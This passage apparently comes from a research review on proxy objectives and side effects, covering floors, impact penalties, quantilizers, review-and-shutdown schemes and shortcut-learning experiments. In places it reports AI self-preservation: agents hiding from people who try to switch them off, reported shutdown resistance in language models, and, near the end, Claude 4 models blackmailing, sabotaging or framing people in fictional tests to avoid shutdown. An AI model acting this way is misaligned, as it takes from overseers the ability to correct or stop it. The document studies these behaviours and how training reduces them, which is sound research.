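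Such floors also rule out many improvements. If the recommender system's revenue, quality, diversity and well-being start at (3, 3, 6, 6), an agent that maximizes revenue plus quality can still use the 10 spare units of attention. From (1, 5, 5, 7), which has the same true utility of 18 but uses all 100 units, it can do nothing. To raise one attribute it would have to lower another, so the system cannot move to (5, 5, 5, 5), worth 20. (Complements in production, such as the factory's upkeep and safety, are an exception, because raising one can free resources.)

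Lower floors give the agent more freedom but weaken the principal's guarantee. If the floor is 1 for revenue and 4 for each of the other attributes, the agent moves from (1, 5, 5, 7) to (5.83, 5.83, 4, 4), which is worth 19.66. But the floors alone guarantee only 13, and anything above that depends on the proxy objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a slightly different restriction in their Proposition 2. Their agent keeps every unmentioned attribute fixed but may trade the mentioned ones against each other. If the proxy scores the mentioned attributes by their value to the principal, given the present levels of the rest, then any gain in the proxy score is an equal gain in true utility. Starting from (1, 5, 5, 7), with diversity and well-being held fixed, the agent moves revenue and quality to 3.61 each, and true utility rises to 19.21. Floors at present levels would have prevented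 this because quality falls. Allowing such trades requires the principal to know how much revenue is worth relative to quality.

The principal can do better still by changing which attributes the agent may trade. Suppose each new proxy covers only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds all the others constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the system then converges to the best state if returns never increase. At (1, 5, 5, 7), the most and least sensitive attributes are revenue and well-being, and an agent that trades only between them goes straight to (5, 5, 5, 5).

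All of this requires the agent to keep a set of attributes unchanged, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe that set as presumably large and unknown. Some researchers have therefore tried to limit an agent's total resource use or total effect, which doesn't require a list of attributes.

### Every attribute listed, with the wrong weights

Including an attribute in the proxy objective protects it less than giving it a floor. Cross and colleagues study an agent whose training guarantees that it values everything the principal values, but not that it makes the same trade-offs. They call its objective a *tradeoff proxy*.

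Such an agent approaches the *Pareto frontier* as it becomes more powerful. This is the set of feasible states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. Anywhere else, the agent could raise its score by increasing one attribute without lowering any other. The principal's best state is on the frontier, but some very bad states may be there too.

Theorem 6.1 applies when the set of feasible states is bounded. For any utility level η below the best achievable, some tradeoff proxy will eventually bring expected true utility down to η or lower if and only if the frontier contains a state worth η or less. To prove the "if" part, Cross and colleagues take such a state and construct a surface that touches the feasible region only there. Any point on the surface that has more of one attribute than another point also has less of some other attribute. The surface is therefore a contour of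 some objective that rises with every attribute, and the chosen state scores highest on that objective among all feasible states.

Their example is a restaurant run by an agent that cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals but lower satisfaction. At one end of the frontier, the restaurant serves the most meals and satisfaction is zero, and some objective that gives weight to both attributes is highest there.

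The recommender system shows what such an objective might look like. Let the agent maximize

revenue + (quality² + diversity² + well-being²)/40.

More of any attribute raises this score, but the first few units of quality, diversity or well-being add almost nothing. The agent therefore puts everything into revenue and ends at (10, 0, 0, 0), which scores 10, while (5, 5, 5, 5) scores only 6.875. True utility at the agent's end point is also 10, lower than the 14.14 reached with a proxy that left out diversity and well-being.

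Floors limit this kind of damage. If every attribute had a floor of 4, the worst state on the frontier would have one attribute at 7.21 and the rest at 4, for a true utility of 19.21. The principal needs a rough idea of what is acceptable to set these floors, but not exact weights.

Cross and colleagues prove that harmful tradeoff proxies exist, but they say this does not make them likely. Estimating how likely they are would require knowing which objectives training tends to produce. They also find that a tradeoff proxy can reach the lowest utility in the feasible region only if the region has an unusual shape, such as a rhombus with two isolated corners.

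### Unlisted attributes that cannot fall far

Complete lists are rare, but a partial list can be enough, for example when even the worst values the unlisted attributes can reach are harmless. Suppose a hotel tells its manager to cut the heating bill and protects only the temperature of the guest rooms. The corridors can get no colder than the weather makes them. That might mean a few complaints in Lisbon, but in Helsinki the pipes could freeze, so the list is adequate only in Lisbon.

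A designer can test whether a list is enough by setting every unlisted attribute to the lowest value it can reach, all at once, and asking whether the principal would accept the result. Testing the attributes one at a time is not enough, for the same reason that Neth's Actual Balance condition missed the harm in the recommender system that started at (4, 4, 4, 4). A rule requiring diversity of at least 5 would produce a true utility of 19.86 out of a possible 20 if something kept well-being from falling below 4, but it produces 17.25 when well-being can fall to 0.

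The test covers only attributes that somebody can name. It also relies on the floors staying where they are, and some of them depend on what the agent currently cannot do.

### Unlisted attributes tied to listed ones

A rule that requires dairies to heat their milk protects customers from many kinds of bacteria that the rule doesn't name. If the rule instead limited the count of one species, a dairy could comply with a treatment that killed only that species. A rule protects an unlisted attribute if the way of complying that is best for the optimizer's objective also preserves that attribute. Working out what that way is gives stronger evidence of protection than past data showing that two attributes rise and fall together, since optimization can break such correlations.

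Suppose well-being in the recommender system can never be less than half of diversity. A rule that keeps diversity at 5 then keeps well-being at 2.5, and true utility is 19.23.

Wang and Huang acknowledge such ties between dimensions of quality. An agent that reasons more carefully to improve its measured accuracy may also become more coherent, even if nobody measures coherence. They argue that these ties reduce the neglect of unmeasured dimensions but don't eliminate it if some of those dimensions are only loosely tied to the measured ones.

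### Agents that can affect only a few things

A short list may also be enough because the agent has no use for most of what people value. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) shows how a robot can work out which permissions matter to its task. The paper describes the robot's surroundings as a set of *features*, such as the position of a box or whether a door is open. The robot knows that it may change *free* features and may not change *locked* ones. The user hasn't told it whether it may change *unknown* ones.

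The robot treats unknown features as locked, so the user's list specifies what the robot may change rather than what it may not. Forgetting an item makes the robot slower or less useful but not more dangerous.

In one example, a robot has to reach a switch and turn it off. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet, and the alternatives involve boxes and closed doors. An unknown feature is *relevant* if the robot's best plan would change it under some combination of permissions. The algorithm finds the relevant features by forbidding changes to some features and planning again.

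1. With nothing locked, the best route dirties the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. With the carpet locked, the best route moves box 1 and opens door 2, so both are relevant.
3. With the carpet and box 1 locked, the best route moves box 2 and opens door 2.
4. With the carpet and both boxes locked, the robot walks around the boxes and opens door 2.

Further combinations of these four features add nothing new. Box 3 and door 3 never come up, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them, however much the user cares. In the worst case, the number of plans to compute doubles with each relevant feature, but the algorithm can often skip combinations whose best plan it already knows, as it does here for 11 of 16.

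If the user will answer questions about only *k* features, the robot chooses the ones with the smallest *maximum regret*. The regret of a question is how much better the robot could have done by asking a different one. Suppose the robot can ask about one feature and already has a permitted route of 20 steps. Crossing the carpet would take 4 steps, and going through door 2 without moving a box would take 12. If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and door 2 was free, which gives a regret of 8 steps. If it asks about door 2, the worst case is that the door is locked and the carpet was free, which gives a regret of 16, so it should ask about the carpet.

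Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. It always found a question with the smallest maximum regret, and was faster than an exhaustive search. A simpler method that added features greedily was nearly as good when *k* was small, but fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

Treating unknown features as locked can also leave the robot with no permitted plan. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the robot then asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. In a small example, one plan changes features 1 and 2 and the other changes features 1 and 3. The chance of being free to change is 0.5 for feature 1 and 0.6 for each of the others. A robot that starts with one of the features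 most likely to be free asks 2.24 questions on average. Starting with feature 1 lowers the average to 1.7, because both plans need that feature and the robot can stop asking if it is locked.

Computing the relevant features for a particular agent shows whether a list is long enough to cover them. The result depends on the agent's model of the world, which both papers assume is complete. A robot whose features include doors and carpets but not the cat will never ask whether it may frighten the cat. New abilities can also make new plans possible, so the calculation has to be repeated whenever the agent becomes more capable.

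### When most constraints take care of themselves

Convex optimization gives a more general reason to think that a limited list might be enough. In a convex problem, any mixture of two allowed plans is also allowed, and the objective has no separate peaks. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, call a constraint a *support constraint* if removing it would change the best plan. If a plan consists of *d* numbers, called decision variables, there are at most *d* support constraints, even if the problem has millions of constraints.

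Which *d* protections are enough depends on the direction the agent pushes in, so no one could write down just *d* of them in advance and stop. Suppose a plan consists of two numbers, and 1,000 rules confine it to a polygon with 1,000 sides. An agent that goes as far as possible in one direction ends at a corner where two rules meet, and the other 998 make no difference to it. But an agent heading in another direction ends at another corner, and every rule matters for some direction. Finding the two rules needed for a particular agent therefore requires starting with the full list.

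Sampling avoids this problem. In the method of Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, a planner draws *N* constraints independently from some probability distribution and finds the best plan that satisfies them. On average, the chance that this plan violates a new constraint from the same distribution is at most

d/(N + 1).

With 10 decision variables and 999 sampled constraints, the bound is 10/1,000, or 1%. It does not depend on the total number of constraints or on the distribution.

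If a planner draws 1,000 constraints, sets one aside at random, and plans with the other 999, the plan can violate the missing constraint only if that constraint is a support constraint for the full thousand. At most 10 of the thousand are. Calafiore (2009), in *A note on the expected probability of constraint violation*, uses a counting argument to show that the expected probability of violation exactly equals the expected number of support constraints divided by one more than the number of constraints sampled.

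An unlucky sample could do much worse than average, but Campi and Garatti show that this quickly becomes improbable as the sample grows. With 10 variables, 2,942 samples are enough to be 99.999% confident that the chance of violating a new constraint is at most 1%. They write that "the vast majority of constraints takes care of itself". A planner can also count the support constraints after finding the plan. In *Wait and judge*, Campi and Garatti prove that if there are only *k* of them, the guarantee is close to the one for a problem with *k* variables.

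There are several reasons to doubt that valued attributes behave like random samples. If they did, a few thousand protections might cover nearly everything.

People tend to list attributes that are easy to measure or have already caused trouble, rather than choosing them at random. Calafiore and Campi point out that the probability distribution both generates the sample and defines how much each violation counts. A thousand protections drawn from the measurable attributes therefore provide no guarantee about the others. Adding a rule after each failure also breaks the independence assumption, because each new rule depends on what the agent did under the previous ones.

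The bound also weakens as the agent controls more decision variables. With 10,000 variables and 999 protections, *d*/(*N* + 1) is 10, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

Even when a violation is very unlikely, the loss from it may be enormous. Calafiore and Campi give an example with one variable, which the planner wants to keep as low as possible. The variable has to be at least 0 in all but one case in a million, and at least 1,000,000 in the remaining case. A sample of 999 cases will almost certainly miss that one. The planner then chooses 0, which satisfies almost all of the constraints but falls short of one by a million. *Worst-Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* (Kanamori and Takeda, 2010) treats the size of the worst violation as a separate problem and derives a bound for it.

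The method remains useful where a computer can generate the samples. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) uses it to design controllers, where each sample might be a possible sequence of disturbances to the system. Nobody has a comparable way to generate samples of what people value.

### Attributes that multiply with tools

A list that is long enough today may not stay that way. Wang and Huang argue that giving an AI agent more tools, such as a web browser and a database, adds new aspects of quality faster than anyone can check them. Each of *T* tools adds at least one, which is whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds at least one more, such as whether the agent uses the output of one appropriately as input to the other. If a fraction α of all pairs interact, the number of attributes is at least

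T + αT(T − 1)/2.

They state in Proposition 2 that if every check costs at least some fixed amount and the budget for checks grows more slowly than *T*², the share of attributes covered falls towards zero. They think budgets will nearly always grow this slowly, because each new tool costs about as much to connect as the last but more to test against all the existing tools.

The table assumes five checks per tool and takes the number of attributes to be the minimum that the assumptions allow.

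| Tools | Pairs of tools | Checks | Share covered if every pair interacts | Share covered if one pair in ten interacts | Share covered if each tool interacts with six others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 50 | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 500 | 9.9% | 84% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 5,000 | 1.0% | 9.8% | 100% |

The first two columns of shares follow the pattern that Wang and Huang predict, although with few interactions the problem hardly appears before 100 tools. The last column does not, because when each tool interacts with a fixed number of others, the number of attributes grows only in proportion to the number of tools, and the number of checks can grow at the same rate. Wang and Huang assume that α stays constant as tools are added, arguing that it cannot be zero because combining tools would then be pointless. But α can keep shrinking without reaching zero, as it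 does when designers build a large system out of small, mostly separate parts.

The share of attributes covered also depends on how the analyst counts them. Wang and Huang accept that the number of quality dimensions depends on the analyst, and say their results hold as long as it exceeds the number of dimensions measured. That is true of their Proposition 1, but if an analyst combined all the interactions into one attribute, "the tools work well together", there would be only *T* + 1 attributes, and Proposition 2 would no longer follow. A low share also doesn't imply a large loss, because the unchecked pairs might matter little. The last part of Proposition 2, about growing distortion, relies on distortion always increasing as coverage falls, which the coding assistant example contradicts.

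Wang and Huang suggest an experiment that could settle some of this, in which the same model gets tool sets of different sizes and quality is measured on dimensions that the evaluation leaves out. They predict that quality on those dimensions will be worse with more tools.

They also consider the objection that one overall score could evaluate an agent's entire performance, including its interactions, without a list. They reply that a single score compresses everything into one dimension and lets the agent improve in only one direction.

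However, true utility in their model is also a single number, Σ*w*ᵢ*q*ᵢ, where *q*ᵢ is the quality of dimension *i* and *w*ᵢ its true weight. If the overall score equalled true utility, its reward weight on each dimension would be *w*ᵢ. The agent's own weight would then be λ*w*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ, so the agent would choose the best allocation whatever its alignment gap λ. With such a score, the coding assistant would put 25 units of effort into each of the four dimensions, as it does when all four are measured separately.

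The reply is more convincing as a point about learning. A single score doesn't show which part of a long task went wrong, so an agent needs many scored attempts to learn what the score rewards. An overall score is also meant to cover everything, but it covers only what the evaluator notices. If raters judge code by running it and never notice security flaws, those flaws don't affect the score, and the assistant will neglect security.

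## Limits on total resource use, impact and speed

An aggregate budget limits an agent's total resource use or total effect without naming any attribute, so nobody has to compile a list. Suppose that an agent can take at most R units of the shared resource out of attributes, counting every withdrawal, and that no withdrawal costs the principal more than M per unit. The loss of true utility is then at most

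M × R.

It doesn't matter where the agent puts the units it takes, because more of any attribute is never worse.

M must bound the sensitivity of attributes at every level they could fall to, not only at their present levels. Suppose the recommender system starts at (5, 5, 5, 5) and can take 9 units of attention. Each attribute's sensitivity at the start is 0.1, which suggests a maximum loss of 9 × 0.1 = 0.9. But if the system takes all 9 units from well-being, well-being falls to 4, a loss of 1. Its sensitivity at 4 is 0.125, so the correct bound on the loss is 9 × 0.125 = 1.125. If the system puts the 9 units into revenue and quality, the net loss is about 0.14.

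A budget also limits displacement. At the clinic, an hour spent on the newsletter is worth 1 to the owners, an hour of follow-up calls is worth 5, and an hour of training is worth 2. If the manager can cut only 4 hours in total, the loss is at most 20. Protecting the newsletter still makes things worse, because the manager cuts the calls instead and the loss rises from 4 to the maximum of 20. Protecting the calls reduces M from 5 to 2 and the bound from 20 to 8. Protecting a short list of the most valuable attributes therefore works well with a budget, which limits the damage to everything else.

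The bound is not much help when M is very large, since an agent can use its whole budget of cuts on one highly valuable attribute. For example, four hours of cuts could remove the check that catches wrong drug doses. An agent can also use resources that nobody counts, such as patients' time. A clinic with a cap on staff cuts might save time by making patients wait longer on the phone.

Caps on money, computing power or running time are easy to measure and enforce, but they prevent damage only if causing it would take more than the cap allows. A program can delete a company's records in seconds, using almost no money or computing power.

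### A general limit in radiotherapy

Radiotherapy planners use both a list of organs to protect and a general limit. A planner outlines the tumour and nearby organs on a scan, sets a dose for the tumour and limits for the organs, and has a computer choose the beam strengths. X-rays deposit energy all along their path through the body, so treating the tumour also exposes other tissue. If the objective counts only the outlined organs, the optimizer can spare them by sending more dose through muscle or fat that nobody outlined, which planners call *dose dumping*.

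A planner can outline the new hot spot and run the optimizer again, but the dose may then move somewhere else. The alternative is a *normal tissue objective*, which penalizes high doses anywhere outside the tumour and allows less dose farther from it. Planners still set separate limits for organs such as the spinal cord, where damage to a small area can be disastrous. They also have to keep the general limit loose enough for the tumour to get a sufficient dose.

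This works because the software can calculate the dose at every point, outlined or not, in the same unit. The effects of a household robot or a software agent have no common unit, so researchers have had to invent one.

### Penalties on impact

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give a general form for an *impact penalty*. At each step, the agent receives

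r − β × d(s, s′),

where r is its ordinary reward, d measures how far the current state s is from a baseline state s′, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, a robot will walk around a vase, because breaking it would save only a little time, but will still break eggs to make an omelette.

Their measure of d is *relative reachability*. Let R(s; x) be a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. With N possible states, the penalty is the average loss of reachability,

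d(s, s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, and breaking a hundred vases rules out many more.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces the states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most that the agent could score on goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The penalty is

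λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ ΣQᵢ(s, ∅),

where λ is its weight. The reasoning is that a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment becomes worse at many goals, probably including the correct one that nobody managed to write down.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that hides from the people trying to switch it off keeps its ability to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also hinder desirable changes.

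### The choice of baseline

Krakovna and colleagues tested such penalties in *gridworlds*, tiny environments like board games. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent has to reach a goal square. If the baseline is the starting state, both relative reachability and AUP lead the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change.

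Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. To test this, the researchers rewarded an agent for rescuing a vase from a belt before it fell off the end and broke. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so leaving it intact counted as a continuing impact.

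A *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, avoided both problems. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, the agent also has to predict what would happen next after acting and after doing nothing. Doing nothing can itself cause harm. A driver who did nothing on a winding road would crash, so a penalty with this baseline would not discourage the driver from spilling coffee in the car.

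Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds, each with a different possible side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or blocking a moving pallet. AUP with 30 random goals and a stepwise baseline avoided all five. Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests, and an agent with no penalty failed the crate, person and off-switch tests. They attributed relative reachability's failures to its baseline and to its counting only losses, and expected it to pass all five tests if it used their design choices.

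These tests show that particular designs create bad incentives, but they make choosing the penalty's weight, β, look easier than it is. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β for each penalty in each gridworld and kept the one that did best on a hidden score representing the designer's true preferences. A designer who had such a score would not need the penalty, because the agent could be told to maximize the score directly.

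### From gridworlds to larger environments

Calculating relative reachability exactly means comparing every pair of states, which is impractical outside gridworlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread according to simple rules. The paper concluded that both relative reachability and AUP needed more research before use in large, changing environments.

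*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned rewards for building grey cells in marked areas or removing red cells. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells, which the reward ignored. AUP used only one auxiliary goal, taken from a neural network trained to compress views of the environment into a single number. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty. The last column describes a simpler penalty on every cell that differs from its starting state.

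| Task | Side effects with AUP (no penalty = 100%) | Reward with AUP | Simple penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Build, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Build while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher | Usually no reward |

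The simple penalty limited side effects well in static environments, because leaving everything alone also spares the green cells. It was useless in environments that changed on their own. AUP worked to some extent in all four tasks, but a large enough penalty made the agent stop moving entirely. The researchers tested each agent on the levels it had trained on, so these results don't show how the agents would behave on unfamiliar ones.

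*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP by adjusting the weight of the penalty while the agent operates, with guarantees on how often violations occur. These guarantees cover only what somebody has defined as a violation.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) applies a side-effect penalty to language-model agents that ask each other for favours. Some of these favours could harm an absent team. The penalty reduced the rate of harm among such favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of favours granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. This is encouraging, but the penalty covered only harm to the absent team, so it was closer to protecting one party than to limiting impact in general. Automatic feedback about the errors an action later caused was also promising, since it could help agents keep granting favours in safer ways.

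Even a general penalty protects some attributes more than others. AUP measures changes in what the agent can do, so it protects an attribute only if losing it would affect the agent's abilities. A robot that keeps a household awake all night with loud music can do the same things in the morning as before, so it may get no penalty. Using random goals means designers don't have to list the attributes to protect, but it doesn't ensure that the penalty is large where the principal's loss is large.

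### Quantilizers

Another approach is to limit how far an agent departs from behaviour that people already consider acceptable. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents one such proposal, Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*. The announcement illustrates the problem with a machine that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

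A quantilizer starts with a base distribution D, such as the plans that human traders would choose. It ranks these plans by its proxy objective and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities under D. It therefore never chooses a plan a with a probability of more than D(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm from plan a, and is never negative, then

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a).

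The sum is the expected harm of the base behaviour. This bound holds for any kind of harm, including harm to attributes nobody has thought of.

Suppose one in 100,000 of the traders' plans would crash the market, and this plan is also the most profitable. A maximizer that considers the same plans will always choose it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose it one time in 1,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The apple picked is very likely safe, even if we can't vouch for any particular one.

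A protection can still shift harm onto other attributes here, but only to a limited extent. If a rule forbids a fraction p of the base behaviour, the remaining plans become 1/(1 − p) times as likely under the base distribution, so the bound on harm to everything else rises from 1/q to 1/[q(1 − p)] times the original base level. With q = 0.1 and p = 0.2, the bound rises from 10 to 12.5 times that level.

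The bound is less reassuring if the base behaviour is already harmful, or if the agent makes many separate choices. Three choices with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence up to 1,000 times as likely as it was under the base behaviour. Choosing one complete plan avoids this, but the designer then needs a base distribution over such plans. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to estimate the expected harm of the base behaviour and how much risk to accept. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers as a response to the harmful tradeoff proxies described earlier, but prove nothing about how well they would work.

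### Changing the proxy before it does damage

A principal can also limit how much an agent changes the world before someone reviews its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this by letting the principal replace the proxy, or switch the agent off, at intervals of length δ.

Frequent reviews are not enough if the agent can be wasteful, because it could do enormous damage between two reviews, however close together they are. By Proposition 3, the principal's best guarantee against such an agent is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing.

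The prospects are better if the agent wastes nothing. Small enough changes are then improvements, by Theorem 3, provided the proxy covers the most sensitive attributes. Proposition 4 uses this result to set a speed limit. If the agent's rate of change stays below ε, it moves less than εδ between reviews, and the principal is sure to gain if every state within that distance is close enough for Theorem 3 to apply.

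For example, suppose the recommender system starts at (3, 3, 6, 6) and maximizes revenue plus quality. It moves one unit of attention a day, beginning with the 10 spare units and then drawing evenly on diversity and well-being. True utility peaks at 20 on day 32. A principal who reviews the system weekly sees a value of 19.99 on day 35 and can stop it with almost no loss. If the system instead moves 20 units a day, it reaches (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) on day five, before the first review. To keep the same control, the principal would have to review it about every eight hours.

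The guarantee can stop applying before the system reaches the best state. At (4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 6.27), true utility is 19.77, but three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity. If the proxy can cover only two attributes, Theorem 3 no longer determines which two to choose. Proposition 5, the method from the previous section that trades only between the most and least sensitive attributes, avoids this problem.

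Neth objects that these methods require the information that proxies are supposed to make unnecessary. Different attributes need to be in the proxy at different times, so the principal must be able to measure all of them. Working out their sensitivities also requires measuring true utility. In Proposition 5, the agent has to hold the other attributes constant, which may be impossible if nobody can measure them.

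### Stopping early

Neth proposes a less demanding method called *chill optimization*. The principal builds the best proxy it can, lets the agent pursue it until true utility starts to fall, then stops the agent and looks for a better proxy. The principal needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. The method doesn't guarantee an improvement, because a bad proxy might lower true utility from the start.

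Delay makes the method less effective. In the example with one unit a day, suppose people notice a decline 30 days after it begins. They stop the system on day 62, when true utility has fallen from 20 to 18.97, which is still higher than the initial 18. At 20 units a day, the system would finish long before anyone noticed. The method also depends on the agent allowing people to switch it off. Neth mentions some evidence that language models resist shutdown, although it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

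Marklund and colleagues have a theorem about limiting an agent in this way, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Let P₀ be an even mixture of the policies that would be best for an agent with no information about the world or the designer's wishes. Their limited agent chooses the mixture P that maximizes

λ × (expected proxy score) − KL(P ‖ P₀).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much P differs from P₀. A small λ keeps the agent close to P₀, and a large λ lets it pursue the proxy almost without restraint. The researchers compare this to stopping training early and to penalizing a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, both common practices in AI training.

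According to the theorem, some proxy and some value of λ will give a better average result than P₀, however little information about the true reward the designer can convey. The theorem requires only that some policies in P₀ sometimes do better than others.

This is weaker than the paper's summary, which states that constraining capabilities by the right amount "not only averts catastrophe but yields valuable outcomes". The theorem does not show that every proxy has a useful value of λ, how to find that value, or that the improvement is more than tiny.

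However, the formula limits expected harm for every proxy. If the expected proxy scores of any two policies in P₀ differ by at most W, the agent's probability of choosing any policy is at most e^(λW) times that policy's probability under P₀. When λW is 2.3, this factor is about 10, as it is for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Expected harm is then at most about ten times its level under P₀, even if the proxy is badly chosen.

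## Controlled experiments with neural networks, workers and teachers

Experiments on machines and people have found that when someone protects or rewards one attribute, an attribute left out can fall, stay the same, or rise, though only a fall counts as displacement.

### Image classifiers with two shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the right label in a classifier's training pictures but has nothing to do with the thing being labelled. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, studied what happens when someone removes one of two shortcuts. They built UrbanCars, a set of pictures that each show a car on a background with another object beside it. The classifier has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks.

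In the training pictures, 95% of city cars appear in city scenes such as alleys, and 95% have a city object such as a fire plug next to them. Country cars appear with country scenes and objects, such as field roads and cows, at the same rates. The two cues are independent, so both match the type of car in about 90% of the pictures, and neither matches in only 0.25%.

With ordinary training, the classifier correctly classified 97.6% of pictures mixed in the same proportions as the training pictures. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were.

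Li and colleagues then tried four correction methods that use labels recording which cue appears in each picture. With labels for only the background, all four made the classifier depend less on the background and more on the object. Labels for only the object had the reverse effect. The table shows two of the methods. DI trains a separate output for each type of cue, and SUBG discards pictures until every combination is equally common. The last column is calculated from the published figures, with equal weight for each of the four possible cases (neither cue misleads, only the background, only the object, or both).

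| Method | Cue labelled | Points lost if background misleads | Points lost if object misleads | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 74.1% |
| DI | Background | −2.2 | 27.0 | 82.5% |
| DI | Object | 36.1 | −2.8 | 77.4% |
| DI | Both | 2.2 | 1.0 | 88.3% |
| SUBG | Background | −1.3 | 36.4 | 75.4% |
| SUBG | Object | 60.2 | −2.5 | 63.9% |
| SUBG | Both | 4.7 | 0.3 | 68.3% |

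When SUBG corrected for the object, the classifier's reliance clearly shifted to the background. The loss from a misleading background was 3.9 times that of a comparable uncorrected classifier. This is probably because one cue can substitute for the other. Once the background no longer predicts the answer, for example, the object still does so 95% of the time, and relying on it is easier than learning what a truck looks like.

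Yet the corrections usually did more good than harm. Applying each of the four methods to each of the two cues separately gives eight corrections. Displacement occurred with all eight, but only one, SUBG with object labels, lowered average accuracy. The gains came mostly from pictures in which both cues mislead. The ordinary classifier got about 28% of these right, and DI with background labels got about 70%. All eight corrections also raised accuracy on whichever kind of picture a classifier handles worst, though some raised it only slightly. On pictures mixed in the same proportions as the training set, where the shortcuts usually work, all eight did slightly worse than ordinary training.

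Labelling both cues reduced both losses under every method but did not always improve results overall. SUBG's average fell to 68.3%, probably because it has to shrink every combination to the size of the rarest.

The same paper's results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, are weaker evidence. Many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and classifiers learn to associate the watermark with cartons. The researchers retrained a classifier on pictures with altered textures to stop it relying on texture. It then relied less on texture but more on the watermark. Adding a watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, up from 30 before the retraining. But ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures of each class, so the difference is three pictures. Most of the other increases in reliance on a shortcut in these tests were below 10%.

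Li and colleagues also proposed a method that avoided the problem. It trains a separate output layer on each type of altered picture and, for each new picture, gives more weight to the layers that seem relevant. On UrbanCars, a misleading background lowered accuracy by 2.1 points and a misleading object lowered it by 2.7. Average accuracy, by the same calculation, was 94.1%. The method doesn't need a label for every picture, but its designers have to name each type of shortcut in advance, which was easy for UrbanCars because they had put both shortcuts in themselves.

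*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, still left measuring how shortcuts affect one another to future research. It noted that the problem is harder when the shortcuts are unknown. More recent experiments have examined the related question of whether correcting a language model in one situation improves it in others.

### Corrections that do not spread

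In tests with fictional scenarios, some Claude 4 models from the AI company Anthropic blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved when given a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
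|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar situations | 15% |
| Similar situations, with answers more likely to give ethical reasons | About 3% |
| The same approach with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |

Armstrong hoped that a machine would learn the general restriction behind the patches if it were given enough of them. The result in the second row of the table is discouraging, because 10,000 examples had only a modest effect even on tests that closely resembled them. Examples that explained the behaviour worked much better.

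The researchers also trained a model on a different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on these examples matched the best result in the table with about 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 85 million. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit than the models trained on situations like those in the tests.

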